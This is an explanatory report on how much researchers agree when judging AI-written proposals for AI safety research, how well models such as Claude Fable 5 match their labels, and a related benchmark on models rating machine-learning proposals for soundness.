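Baig, Joren and Benton measured how much experts agree about proposals for AI safety research in *TASTE* (August 2026). They recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. A model wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, and four researchers scored the proposals for each question. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

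Before discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair 53 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion alone didn't help, as overall agreement afterwards was 49 per cent. Agreement reached 68 per cent only for judgements that a researcher had revised after discussion and felt strongly confident about, which were fewer than a fifth of the total. For the final test, Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other experts agree with the chosen label on these pairs 77 per cent of the time.

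If every pair has a right answer and experts disagree only because of independent random errors, an agent needs about 17 times as many answers when experts agree 53 per cent of the time as when they never err. At 77 per cent agreement, it needs only 1.9 times as many. Filtering therefore makes each label far more informative, but it discards most of the labels, including all those for closely matched pairs.

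Many of the disagreements came from differences in judgement rather than random error. Baig and colleagues used recordings of the discussions to attribute 17 per cent of disagreements to one person misreading the proposal and 9 per cent to one person not knowing about earlier work. More time or better notes could fix those. Another 23 per cent came from different expectations about what experiments would find, and 21 per cent from giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. Rested and careful experts would still disagree for those reasons, and more votes would only show which view is more common.

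The experts also had little time. A commenter on the online announcement of *TASTE* calculated that reading and discussion together took about ten minutes per proposal, and objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. Longer reviews might raise agreement but would make each label more expensive.

Models cannot yet take over this judging. Claude Fable 5, the best model that Baig and colleagues tested, matched the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, and the others did no better than chance. Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 per cent when it was allowed to reason for longer. Models erred partly because they gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Some also changed their preferences by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order.

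*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a larger collection of 1,099 machine-learning proposals, reconstructed from conference submissions that human reviewers had scored for soundness. The models approved weak proposals 74 per cent of the time. Stricter instructions mostly made them reject more good proposals instead, without making them better at telling good proposals from weak ones.
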